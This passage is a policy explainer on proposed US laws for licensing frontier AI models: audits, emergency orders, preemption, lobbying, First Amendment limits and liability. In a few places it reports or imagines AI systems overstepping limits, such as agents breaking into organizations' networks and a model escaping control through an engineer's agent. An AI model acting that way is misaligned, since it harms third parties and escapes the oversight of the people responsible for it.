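When an auditor recommends a correction, the company has 14 days to describe what it has done or intends to do, and the auditor then has seven days to say whether that is adequate. The bill sets a fine for not replying, but does not clearly set one for replying with an inadequate plan. The under secretary's rules might close that gap. If the auditor finds an "imminent catastrophic risk," it must refer the matter to the commerce secretary within 72 hours.

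The secretary could then suspend the model's development, internal use or release. This is the part of the bill that reaches training. A provisional order lasts up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). Without a renewal, the two together could hold a model back for

45 + 90 = 135 days.

The secretary can renew a final order only with a fresh finding. The company can ask for a quick hearing, where the secretary must justify the order, and then go to federal court in Washington. Disobeying costs up to $10 million per violation per day.

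The trigger may be easier to meet than it sounds. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one. Because those words describe the risk rather than the harm, a literal reading would cover any material risk of catastrophe that exists today, even if the harm were years away. A judge would probably expect more urgency before upholding an order.

*Congress moves at tech pace* describes the FRONTIER Act as "a visibility bill at heart," with "a big stick attached." That seems right, because a company can train and release a model without anyone's approval, and the government has to find a reason to stop it.

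The FRONTIER Act would give some useful visibility into incidents. The state laws require developers to report stolen weights or a loss of control only if someone is hurt, but the Act would require a report even if no one is. After an intrusion like the one at Hugging Face, the developer would probably have 72 hours to report it.

In return, the original bill would override state rules on transparency, audits and incident reporting, including those in California, New York and Illinois. It would also allow federal officials to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk only through an emergency order. An administration that wanted to repeat the June ban on those grounds would have to give written reasons and defend them at a hearing. It could presumably still impose export controls for a different reason, such as keeping a model from a foreign military.

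Trahan has since revised the bill. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the new version leaves stronger state laws in place and that Obernolte is not formally attached to it. The bill still relies on outside auditors and lets the government block dangerous models, but it sets no binding federal safety standards. Without them, it falls short of what Public Citizen, the Alliance for Secure AI and other groups asked the Senate for in September. Their letter, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), listed government-set standards, mandatory independent audits and freedom for states to go further as minimum requirements.

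### The MONITOR Act licenses releases

Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, 2026. In September he had written in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) that putting independent monitors inside AI companies was one of the most promising ideas he had heard, and that Congress should require it.

The bill creates what Hashim and colleagues call a full licensing regime, because a developer must get approval before releasing an advanced model. The process is similar to drug approval. Independent verification organizations evaluate the model, and a new regulator in the Commerce Department can keep it off the market.

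The case for private testers is that nobody yet knows how to do the job, and a market for licensed auditors would attract money and talent to the problem. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, argues that evaluators still can't say when they have tested enough to call a system safe. Only a few small groups, such as METR and Apollo Research, now work on this. The weakness is that an auditor who depends on a few large clients has a reason to keep them happy, a problem already familiar in accounting. With perhaps half a dozen frontier developers to serve, an AI auditor that lost one client could lose a large part of its income.

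A license to release a model does not have to cover training or internal use. Approval under MONITOR is for release, so a company that was refused a license could seemingly keep the model and use it to write code or build its next model.

### The SAFE AI Act tests models before anyone uses them

Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, published an outline of the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Act on November 19. A discussion draft followed in early December, so the bill's wording could still change.

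Maloy said companies should "show they've done their homework before those systems go into wide use," according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Under the draft, government evaluators would work inside the companies and test each model before its developer used it internally or released it. Models would have to meet government standards, and the commerce secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

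SAFE comes close to requiring a license but doesn't quite do so. Under MONITOR, a company can't release its model without approval. Under SAFE, as Hashim and colleagues describe it, the government must test the model and can block its release, but the company does not appear to need formal approval. The difference would matter mostly if the evaluators fell behind, and it would disappear if SAFE's final text made companies wait for the results.

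According to Hashim and colleagues, SAFE would also let CAISI regulate the speed of development by making companies "specify" limits on how fast their models' abilities grow, or on what goes into developing them, and then keep to those limits. The word "specify" suggests that each company would propose its own limit, and CAISI would presumably need the power to reject one that was too loose.

A limit on inputs is easier to check. If a company's last model took 10^27 FLOP and its limit were fourfold growth a year, it could use up to 4 × 10^27 for a model one year later. A planned run of 10^28 would have to wait until

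log 10 / log 4 ≈ 1.66 years,

or about 20 months, after the last one. But better algorithms could still make the smaller model far more capable. A limit on capabilities would deal with that, although companies and officials would have to agree on how to measure them, and a company would usually learn that it had exceeded the limit only after training.

CAISI could also require "meaningful human oversight" of development, which Hashim and colleagues believe would let it ban fully automated AI research. A government limit would spare companies the antitrust risk of agreeing on one among themselves.

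The draft would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. It would help Hugging Face, which otherwise might have to prove that OpenAI was careless. It would probably also have helped the person in Australia who lost a place in a fitness class to someone else's agent, if that had happened in the United States.

But the rule would do little for most of the plaintiffs in the current chatbot cases. Adam Raine was a user of ChatGPT, not a third party. Suzanne Adams was a third party, but her son killed her, and the chatbot itself took no action against her. The same is true of the victims at Florida State University. So the rule mostly fits AI agents that act on their own. The final text would also need to settle whether a victim can recover purely financial losses, which negligence law often excludes.

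Most of the draft's measures would take effect after 18 months, though the secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately. If the president signed the bill on March 1, 2027, the testing would begin around September 1, 2028. A company that released a new frontier model every four months would have released four by then. The original FRONTIER Act is not much faster. The department would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and auditors could start work only after that. Very large developers would then have a year from the first license to hire an auditor.

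### Bills with a ban or an emergency stop

Some proposals would let the government stop a model without setting up a regular review. A bipartisan bill that Representative Ted Lieu introduced in July would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

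Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), it would let the government block a model only for a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and companies could pay them as long as the payment didn't depend on the results.

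Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that this draft is much weaker than the original FRONTIER Act and might make it legally harder than it is now to stop a dangerous release. That is plausible, because a statute that lists the only permitted grounds for blocking a model could rule out other grounds that officials rely on today. Such a statute would also give companies clearer protection against a ban without reasons, which Anthropic has more cause to want than most companies.

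Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), the bill would outlaw superintelligent systems and those with listed "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. A license lets a company go ahead if it meets a standard, but this bill would give companies no such option for the systems it bans.

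### The main bills compared

A dash in the table marks a point that Hashim and colleagues, or Reason for the ban, do not address.

| | Risk Evaluation Act (2025) | FRONTIER, original | FRONTIER, revised | MONITOR | SAFE, draft | Superintelligence ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Training above 10^26 FLOP | Training above 10^26 FLOP, with more duties for bigger companies | Advanced models | Advanced models | Frontier models | Superintelligence or "precursor" traits |
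| Stage controlled | Release | Training, internal use and release, by emergency order only | — | Release | Internal use and release; limits on development | Development |
| Tester | Energy Department | Licensed auditors | Independent verification organizations | Independent verification organizations | Government evaluators | — |
| Power to block | Against developers who don't take part | Orders of 45 and 90 days | Yes | Yes, no release without approval | Yes, plus emergency orders | Outright ban |
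| Liability | No new rule | Same for developers; auditors mostly immune | — | — | For models' unintended actions against third parties | — |
| State law | Not displaced | Displaces state frontier rules | Stronger laws stay | Stronger laws stay | Stronger laws stay | — |
| Start | Program within 90 days | Most duties after a year | — | — | Emergency orders almost at once, most of the rest after 18 months | — |
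| Status | In committee since September 2025 | In committee since July 2026 | Published by early December 2026 | Introduced December 3, 2026 | Not yet introduced | Introduced September 2026 |
| A license for developers? | No, though it could lead to one | No, only for auditors | No | Yes, for release | Nearly | No |

None of these bills would require a permit before each training run. SAFE comes closest through its limits on growth, and the original FRONTIER Act would let the secretary suspend a run that had become dangerous.

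### One model under MONITOR and SAFE

Suppose both bills had passed and were fully in force by 2030. A company wants to start a large training run in January, give the finished model to its own engineers in April and sell it to the public in July. The model turns out to be very good at breaking into computer networks.

In January, the company would not need approval under MONITOR. Under SAFE, it might already have had to change its plan, because a run over its growth limit would have to be smaller or start later. A run within the limit could go ahead under both bills, since nobody would know about the model's hacking ability yet.

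The difference is larger in April. Under SAFE, government evaluators would test the model before the engineers could use it, and could find the problem while the model was still isolated. The secretary could then issue an emergency order if the danger was serious enough. Under MONITOR, the company could probably start using the model. If it escaped through an engineer's agent in May, the license would not have helped, because the company would not yet have applied for one.

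By July, either law could keep the model from the public. Under MONITOR, an outside organization would evaluate it, and the company would have to wait for approval. Under SAFE, the model would have to meet the government's standards, and the secretary could block it. The company might respond by adding filters that block requests for help with hacking. Officials would have to judge the filters as well as the model. If the company planned to publish the weights, officials should probably give the filters little credit, because users could remove them.

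Suppose the model passes, and in September one of its agents breaks into a hospital's computers while doing an ordinary task for a customer. Under SAFE, the hospital could sue the developer over the agent's unintended action, and the secretary could order the company to restrict the model if the incident showed a serious enough danger. Under MONITOR, the hospital might have to rely on ordinary negligence law, and the developer would probably tell the jury that the government had approved the model. In most states, compliance with a federal safety rule is evidence that a company was careful, though it usually doesn't settle the question.

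## Why has no licensing law passed?

No bill to license frontier models appears to have reached a vote of the full House or Senate, but two state legislatures have passed bills that came close to licensing. California's SB 1047, passed in August 2024, would have barred companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm," such as mass deaths or at least $500 million in damage. Governor Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024. New York's original RAISE Act, passed in June 2025, contained a similar ban, which Governor Hochul's amendments removed. Under both bills, companies would have judged the risk themselves, and the state attorney general could have sued if they judged badly.

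SB 1047 covered models that took more than 10^26 FLOP and over $100 million to train. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, as did several of California's Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi. Elon Musk supported it. After winning some changes, Anthropic said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

In his veto message, Newsom objected that the bill focused on the largest and most expensive models. He wrote that smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous, so the law could give the public a false sense of security. That criticism is fair, but it probably wasn't the deciding reason for the veto, because a year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations. The bigger difference between the two bills is that SB 53 never forbids a developer to release a model.

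### The fight over state laws

In Congress, the debate over safety rules has become linked to preemption, which means federal law overriding state law. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on July 1 to remove that clause. Republican leaders then tried to add preemption to the annual defense bill, but that attempt had also failed by early December.

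On December 11, 2025, Trump tried to curb state AI laws without Congress. In an executive order, he told the attorney general to set up a task force to sue states over those laws, and the Commerce Department to list the ones it considered onerous. He also threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with laws on the list.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a nonprofit, has contested every federal attempt at preemption since then, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). Its position has good legal support. In *Louisiana Public Service Commission v. FCC* (1986), the Supreme Court held that a federal agency can displace state law only within the authority Congress has given it. The task force could argue instead that one state's rules burden interstate commerce, but the Court rejected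 a similar challenge to California's pork standards in *National Pork Producers v. Ross* (2023).

Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?* treats Colorado as the test case. Colorado's 2024 law dealt with discrimination by automated systems in decisions such as hiring and lending, so a ruling on it may have little bearing on frontier models. No court appears to have blocked the frontier laws of California, New York or Illinois.

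Preemption has so far delayed federal safety bills more than it has removed state ones. Representatives Obernolte and Trahan's first draft, in June 2026, would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that groups representing industry, civil society and labor all opposed that draft. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain in Senator Cantwell’s Frontier AI Framework* (2026), Juan Londono of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that a federal law is worth having only if it replaces the states' "regulatory patchwork." By contrast, the coalition that wrote to the Senate in September urged Congress not to trade strong state laws for "weaker federal standards," according to ARI's copy of the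 letter.

Sponsors therefore lost the support of safety groups and many Democrats if they included preemption, and of much of the industry and most Republicans if they left it out. The three bills pending in December 2026 all leave stronger state laws in place, which Hashim and colleagues call "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable." Leaving those laws in place may lose the bills Republican votes.

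### Where the bills stopped

Members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills by mid-September (Bullis 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). Committees had approved 11 over the summer, but leaders had not brought any of them to the House floor (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer, But None Has Reached the House Floor*). Hawley and Blumenthal's Risk Evaluation Act has been in a Senate committee since September 2025.

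Republican leaders gave their reasons that same week. House Speaker Mike Johnson said AI companies "can self-police," according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). Trump called the warnings about AI a "hoax" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. Senate Majority Leader John Thune was working on a bill with Democrat Amy Klobuchar but wasn't sure it would get "any traction." His deputy, John Barrasso, didn't see a solution that would come to a vote. Roll Call found that neither party had united behind a plan, so Republican leaders are not solely responsible for the lack of a law.

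Trump's administration forced Anthropic to disable two models in June, so his objection can't be to government control of models as such. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, describes the administration's unpublished testing framework as a licensing system in practice. A statute would require officials to apply published standards and let companies appeal, which would take some discretion away from the president.

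### Lobbying and election money

OpenAI reported spending $1.76 million on federal lobbying in 2024, up from $260,000 in 2023. Meta reported about $24 million, though that covered every issue it lobbied on. The industry's election spending is larger. Super PACs may spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. They put $79 million of AI money into 68 House and Senate races in the 2026 cycle, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

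The money came from two rival networks. Leading the Future, which wants light regulation and a single national rulebook, launched in August 2025 with about $100 million. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is another of its biggest donors. Public First, which wants stronger safeguards, has significant backing from Anthropic. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Amodei gave it $1 million and that Anthropic has given millions more to an associated nonprofit on condition that it doesn't spend the money on elections.

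The networks spent $50.7 million on primaries, including $21.3 million (42 percent) on a single congressional race in New York, where Alex Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act, was running. By Stan's later figures, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. In the November competitive races, Leading the Future spent the most, $4.8 million, supporting a Republican in South Carolina, who lost.

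The AI super PACs' ads often weren't about AI. One promoted a Democrat in Utah who had "fought back against MAGA", and another promoted a "MAGA warrior" in Texas (Koltai, 2026, *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*). The election results are therefore weak evidence of what voters think of licensing. The spending may have worked mainly as a threat. Sledge describes the strategy, borrowed from the cryptocurrency industry, as building a huge fund and using it to punish candidates who favor regulation. Voting records don't show whether a member of Congress kept quiet out of fear of this, so nobody can measure how many did.

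### What changes in January 2027

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November. In January they will take over the committees and gain subpoena power, according to Bracy (2026) in *Democratic midterm wins set stage for tougher tech and AI scrutiny*. They will also decide which bills get a hearing and a floor vote. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee and in line to chair it, has called for strong federal standards and independent testing. Rijo (2026), in *Democrats win Congress*, expects the election result to upend Republican plans for preemption.

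Every pending bill expires when the current Congress ends on January 3. Senator Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act only 31 days before that, so he and the other sponsors will almost certainly have to start again.

Early counts gave Democrats up to 56 Senate seats and 261 House seats, according to Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*. Most bills need 60 votes to get through the Senate, so if every Democrat voted for a licensing bill, it would still need

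60 − 56 = 4

Republican senators. But Trump can veto it, as Revell (2026), in *How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI*, points out. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, which would require

67 − 56 = 11 Republican senators

290 − 261 = 29 Republican representatives.

Hashim predicts that a bill with mandatory testing and approval will pass in the first few months of 2027, and that Trump might sign it because he hates losing. Passage is plausible, but Trump called the whole issue a hoax in September, so a veto now looks like the main political obstacle.

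### Would a license protect the biggest companies?

Marc Andreessen warned in 2023 that regulation could create a cartel of government-approved AI companies. His reasoning is partly sound, because much of the cost of applying for a license is the same for every company. If approval costs $5 million, a company with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.05 percent of that revenue, while a startup that has raised $20 million would spend a quarter of its money.

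Supporters of regulation reply that a law can exempt the startup. The original FRONTIER Act puts its heaviest duties on what Representative Scott Franklin, a Republican co-sponsor, called "the handful of companies" building the most advanced models, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). A threshold of 10^26 FLOP also does much of this by itself. If a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, a run of that size takes

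10^26 / (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds ≈ 69 million chip-hours,

which costs about $140 million. A $5 million license would add less than 4 percent.

The objection that licensing would cause delays is harder to answer. An established company can keep selling its old model while it waits for approval, but a new company may have nothing else to sell. A deadline for the agency would help, and so would reviewing newcomers first.

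### Would it miss the dangerous models?

Newsom's point about small models has become stronger since his veto. In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3, a model with 37 billion active parameters trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the usual formula, that took

6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP,

about a thirtieth of the threshold. A month later the company's R1, which it built on V3, roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on several tests of mathematics and programming. As methods improve, dangerous models can fall below a fixed line, and as chips get cheaper, ordinary developers can end up above it.

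Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, who studied compute thresholds in 2024, defend them as a first filter. Regulators can use computation to decide which models to examine, then run tests to find the dangerous ones. New abilities also tend to appear first in the largest training runs, so officials who test those models will know what to look for in smaller ones later. The objection is therefore a good reason to let an agency adjust the threshold, but a weaker reason to have no license.

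A US license also can't stop a company in China from publishing its model's weights. Open-weight models are quickly becoming more popular in the United States, according to *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026). If Washington held back American open-weight models, users might switch to foreign ones that no American official had tested. The Abundance Institute, a nonprofit that promotes new technology, says in its *Public Interest Comment* (2024) to the Commerce Department that open models increase competition.

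Congress could regulate the American cloud companies that host foreign models, but not everyone who runs those models on their own computers. So a license would mostly delay public access to a model's abilities. If foreign open-weight models are six months behind, refusing to approve an American model would delay access by about six months. Software companies could use that time to fix weaknesses that the model would have found. Six months would help less against a biological weapon, because vaccines and stockpiles usually take longer to produce.

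### Can officials judge a model, and can the country wait?

An agency that can't tell a safe model from a dangerous one will either approve everything or delay everything, and most of the experts work for the companies. Senator Thom Tillis, a Republican who rejected Trump's talk of a hoax, said the industry should work out the rules first and Congress could then "codify some of them," Roll Call reported.

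But CAISI's staff found serious flaws in ChatGPT Agent in 2025, so the government already has some skilled testers. It could pay for more by charging AI companies fees, as the Food and Drug Administration has done with drug companies since 1992. Those fees let the FDA hire more reviewers, and its reviews have become considerably faster. An agency with no authority over models will struggle to attract people who want to regulate them, so waiting for expertise could delay a law for a long time.

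Speaker Johnson's main worry is China. He said a moratorium on AI development would mean "we will lose our edge." A license is not a moratorium, but if American companies are six months ahead, a three-month licensing review could halve their lead in the market.

Requiring permission to release a model would shrink the lead in research less, because a company can keep working while it waits, though it would lose sales and feedback from users. A law could also require better security to stop rivals from stealing models. China's own approval system requires companies to register public chatbots and submit to a security assessment, and its regulator had registered 346 services by the end of March 2025. Those reviews are largely about political content, so safety reviews might take longer, but Chinese companies can still compete while they wait for officials. The argument about China is much stronger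 against a license for training runs, which would delay the research too.

### Is requiring approval a prior restraint?

A prior restraint is a government order that forbids speech in advance, and courts presume that it violates the First Amendment. In *New York Times v. United States* (1971), the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing a secret history of the Vietnam War. Justice Potter Stewart wanted proof of "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country. In *United States v. Progressive* (1979), a judge took the rare step of blocking a magazine article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar information.

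If releasing a model is speech, requiring a license to release it looks like censorship. In *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, Londono (2026) argues that the government's existing power to punish AI companies has few clear limits and puts protected expression at risk.

Courts came closest to this question in the 1990s, when the government treated encryption software as a weapon and required a license to export it. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle and a paper describing it. According to an essay in Lawfare, a legal publication, the State Department refused permission for both. Bernstein sued, and the trial judge held that source code, the version of a program that people write and read, is speech, and that the licensing scheme was an unconstitutional prior restraint.

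In 1999 a Ninth Circuit panel agreed, two to one, in *Bernstein*. The rules let officials refuse a license whenever they thought national security required it, set no firm limit on how long a decision could take, and kept judges from reviewing a refusal. But the panel stressed that it was not holding that all software is expressive. The *Bernstein* opinion is not binding on any court, because the Ninth Circuit withdrew it so that more of its judges could rehear the case. The government relaxed its rules before they did.

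Other judges gave source code less protection. Philip Karn, an engineer, asked to export a textbook on cryptography and a disk containing the source code printed in it. The government allowed the book but refused the disk, and in 1996 a federal judge in Washington upheld the refusal. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas, but that courts must also consider what the code can do when it is run. The ruling allowed Peter Junger, a law professor who wanted to post encryption programs online, to continue his case, but it did not strike down the license requirement.

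### Are weights more like a book or a machine?

*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) concludes that the First Amendment probably doesn't protect a model's weights, which are billions of numbers that nobody can read. It compares them to object code, the version of a program that only a computer can use. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment does protect training algorithms, which engineers write and discuss with one another. Although Scher works at MIRI, which wants strict limits on AI, the paper advises lawmakers to plan for a high level of First Amendment protection.

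An opposing essay in Lawfare argues that language models have "a clear claim to treatment as a form of pure speech" because they model expression and are made from it. A court that agreed would apply strict scrutiny. Most laws fail this test, which requires the government to show that a law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest.

The reply, as in the injury suits, is that a model's output is nobody's speech. Salib (2024), a law professor, argues that companies design systems like ChatGPT to say almost anything, so an answer expresses neither the company's views nor the user's. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* gives the example of ChatGPT's opinion that Paul is the best Beatle, which everyone at OpenAI might reject. The argument seems right for that example, but weaker when a user asks a model to help write a pamphlet. Users' right to receive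 speech also matters, and the Supreme Court has applied it even to foreign propaganda. Salib accepts that some First Amendment protection would remain, but under a less demanding test.

### How a license could survive

A license doesn't have to meet the standard for a newspaper ban. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, the Supreme Court required the government to decide promptly, provide quick access to a judge, and prove that a refusal was justified. Other cases require clear standards, so that officials can't refuse whatever they dislike. The original FRONTIER Act's emergency orders have time limits, hearings and appeals, which bring them much closer to these requirements than the ban on Anthropic's models in June. Vagle recommends including such protections in any license for weights, whether or not weights are speech.

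The safest approach is to regulate what a model does. In *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Vartuli* (2000), the Second Circuit held that the government could require the seller of a currency futures trading program to register. The program told customers when to buy and sell, and the seller expected them to follow its signals mechanically. An AI agent that breaks into computers acts even more directly than that program did. If a license depended on whether a model can hack a network or copy itself, a court would probably treat the rule as a limit on conduct that burdens speech only incidentally. The rule would then have to serve an important public interest without restricting much more speech than necessary.

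Tests for biological weapons are harder to defend this way, because the danger comes from the text the model writes. A judge might call the tests a restriction on content and apply strict scrutiny. Mark and Scher think a license could still survive that scrutiny. They rely on *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court let the government forbid even training designated terrorist groups in peaceful dispute resolution, without requiring proof that an attack was imminent.

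The strength of the constitutional objection also depends on which stage the license controls. A company that trains a model or uses it internally publishes nothing, and one that sells access keeps the weights to itself. A person who posts weights online for anyone to study looks much more like Bernstein. So the objection is probably strongest for open-weight releases, where advance approval also matters most.

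The First Amendment applies to disclosure laws too, since it also limits the government's power to make companies speak. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) calls California an early test case.

### Why an agency can't do it alone

If Congress doesn't pass a licensing law, a president might want an agency to create a license under an older law, but the Supreme Court has made that much harder. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Court held that an agency needs clear authorization from Congress to decide a question of great economic or political importance. The Environmental Protection Agency had relied on the phrase "best system of emission reduction" to shift power generation away from coal, and the Court ruled that the phrase was not clear enough. In *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), the Court told judges to stop deferring to an agency's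 reading of an ambiguous statute.

A general license for frontier models would almost certainly count as a major question under the major questions doctrine. CAISI belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which can write voluntary standards but can't enforce them. Mark and Scher doubt that the Defense Production Act could support a license either.

Congress would therefore have to say plainly that the agency may refuse to approve a model, and on what grounds. It could still leave the technical details to the agency, since *Loper Bright* accepts that a statute may expressly give an agency discretion. But details take time. On Mark and Scher's account, a major rule can spend 90 days in White House review, 60 days in public comment and another 90 days in a second review, or

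90 + 60 + 90 = 240 days,

not counting the time to write it and answer the comments. A company that releases a model every four months would release two while the agency finished one rule. Congress can exempt the agency from these steps, but a court could still strike down a rule that the agency had not properly justified.

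## Can liability do the work of a license?

A licensing agency can require precautions in advance, while liability depends on companies expecting to pay later. Economist Steven Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the classic comparison of the two, names four factors that determine which works better: who knows more about the risk, whether whoever causes the harm can pay for it, whether they might never be sued, and what each system costs to run.

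### The four factors in frontier AI

Liability mostly has the advantage over a license when it comes to knowledge, because a developer knows its own model better than any official does. If it expects to pay for accidents, it can look for the cheapest precaution that works. But the National Security Agency probably knows more than a developer about which cyberattacks would do the most damage, and CAISI has tested models from five companies. A developer can also be wrong about its own model. If the true chance of an accident is 1 in 100 and its staff believe it is 1 in 10,000, they will plan for a hundredth of the true expected cost.

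Frontier developers can afford the damages for nearly everything they have been sued over so far. Anthropic had about $131 billion on hand in October 2026, according to Mowshowitz, and its $1.5 billion copyright settlement was about 1.1 percent of that. Ability to pay becomes a problem only when the damages exceed what the company is worth.

If a company does $40 million of harm and has only a 1 in 4 chance of having to pay, it expects to pay $10 million. The chance of escaping suit varies a lot with the kind of harm. A chatbot leaves a transcript, which makes the families' cases possible. But two of the three organizations that Anthropic's agents broke into had not noticed, so they could not have sued. Harm done with open-weight models is even harder to trace, because the developer keeps no record of what people do with them. After a biological attack, investigators might never learn which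 model the attacker had used.

Liability usually costs less to administer than licensing, since courts act only after somebody is hurt, while an agency has to examine safe models as well as dangerous ones. But lawsuits are expensive. Shavell and Mitchell Polinsky estimated in 2010 that delivering a dollar to the victim of a defective product costs about another dollar in legal and administrative expenses. Licensing would also be unusually cheap here because there are so few frontier developers. An agency with 500 staff at $400,000 each would cost $200 million a year, or about 1.2 percent of the $16.8 billion in revenue that Mowshowitz gives for Anthropic's third quarter alone. The delay to useful models is a bigger drawback of licensing than the expense of running the agency.

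The working-paper version of *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983) concluded that the law should directly constrain activities with significant hazards to health or the environment and leave more typical accidents mainly to liability. Frontier AI involves both kinds of risk. A chatbot that gives one user bad advice resembles the typical accident, while a model that could help someone start an epidemic resembles the hazards that governments regulate, mostly because of the second and third factors.

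### A company that can't pay

A defendant is judgment-proof if it can't pay the full damages that a court could award. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion in harm, and a $700 million precaution would remove the risk. The expected loss is

1/1,000 × $1 trillion = $1 billion,

so the precaution is worth buying. But if the company is worth $500 billion, it can't lose more than that, and it expects to pay at most

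1/1,000 × $500 billion = $500 million.

The company doesn't buy the precaution because it would end up $200 million worse off, even though society as a whole would be $300 million better off. Making lawsuits easier doesn't help, because even a company that is certain to lose in court can't pay more than it has.

Anthropic is bigger than the company in this example. *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* (Constantin, 2026) reports that investors briefly valued it at more than $2 trillion on its first day of trading. On paper it could pay the whole trillion, and so would buy the precaution, but most of its value is investors' expectation of future profits, and much of that would vanish if Claude caused a disaster. If victims could collect only the $131 billion it has on hand, the expected payment would fall to $131 million, less than a fifth of the precaution's cost.

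A company whose customers would all leave after a disaster has a reason to prevent one, and that reason might be deterrent enough. But the threat of a lawsuit adds very little to it, because the owners would already lose their $500 billion when the customers left.

### Making the company insure

The law could require the company to insure against harm that it can't pay for itself. At a fair price, $200 billion of insurance on top of the company's own $500 billion is just enough to change the decision:

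$500 million + 1/1,000 × $200 billion = $700 million.

With any more coverage than that, the company saves money by buying the precaution, because it avoids both its own expected loss and the premium.

This works only if the insurer can tell whether the company has taken the precaution and lowers the premium when it has. Otherwise the company pays the premium either way, and the precaution again saves it only $500 million. The insurer must also be able to pay. The entire US property and casualty industry has a little more than $1 trillion in surplus (assets beyond what it expects to owe), and that money also backs its policies on homes, cars and businesses.

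### Punitive damages for smaller accidents

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, law professor Gabriel Weil proposes a way to collect some of the money before a catastrophe. Because most of the expected harm from AI comes in scenarios where nobody could compensate the victims, he argues, courts should award punitive damages for smaller accidents that arise from the same danger. This would "pull forward" the liability that the company would otherwise escape.

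Suppose the model in the example also has a 1 in 10 chance of causing a $10 million accident, perhaps because an agent escapes and damages someone's servers. The company can't pay for $500 billion of the possible catastrophe, and the expected value of that part is $500 million. To recover it from an accident that happens only one time in ten, a court would have to award

$500 million / (1/10) = $5 billion

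in punitive damages. If the $700 million precaution would prevent both the accident and the catastrophe, the company that skips it now expects to pay

$500 million + 1/10 × ($10 million + $5 billion) ≈ $1 billion,

and it buys the precaution.

Economists have long defended punitive damages as a way to make up for the times wrongdoers aren't caught. They reason that a company held liable for only one in four of the accidents it causes should pay four times the harm from that one. Weil uses punitive damages to make up for a company's inability to pay, a much less familiar idea.

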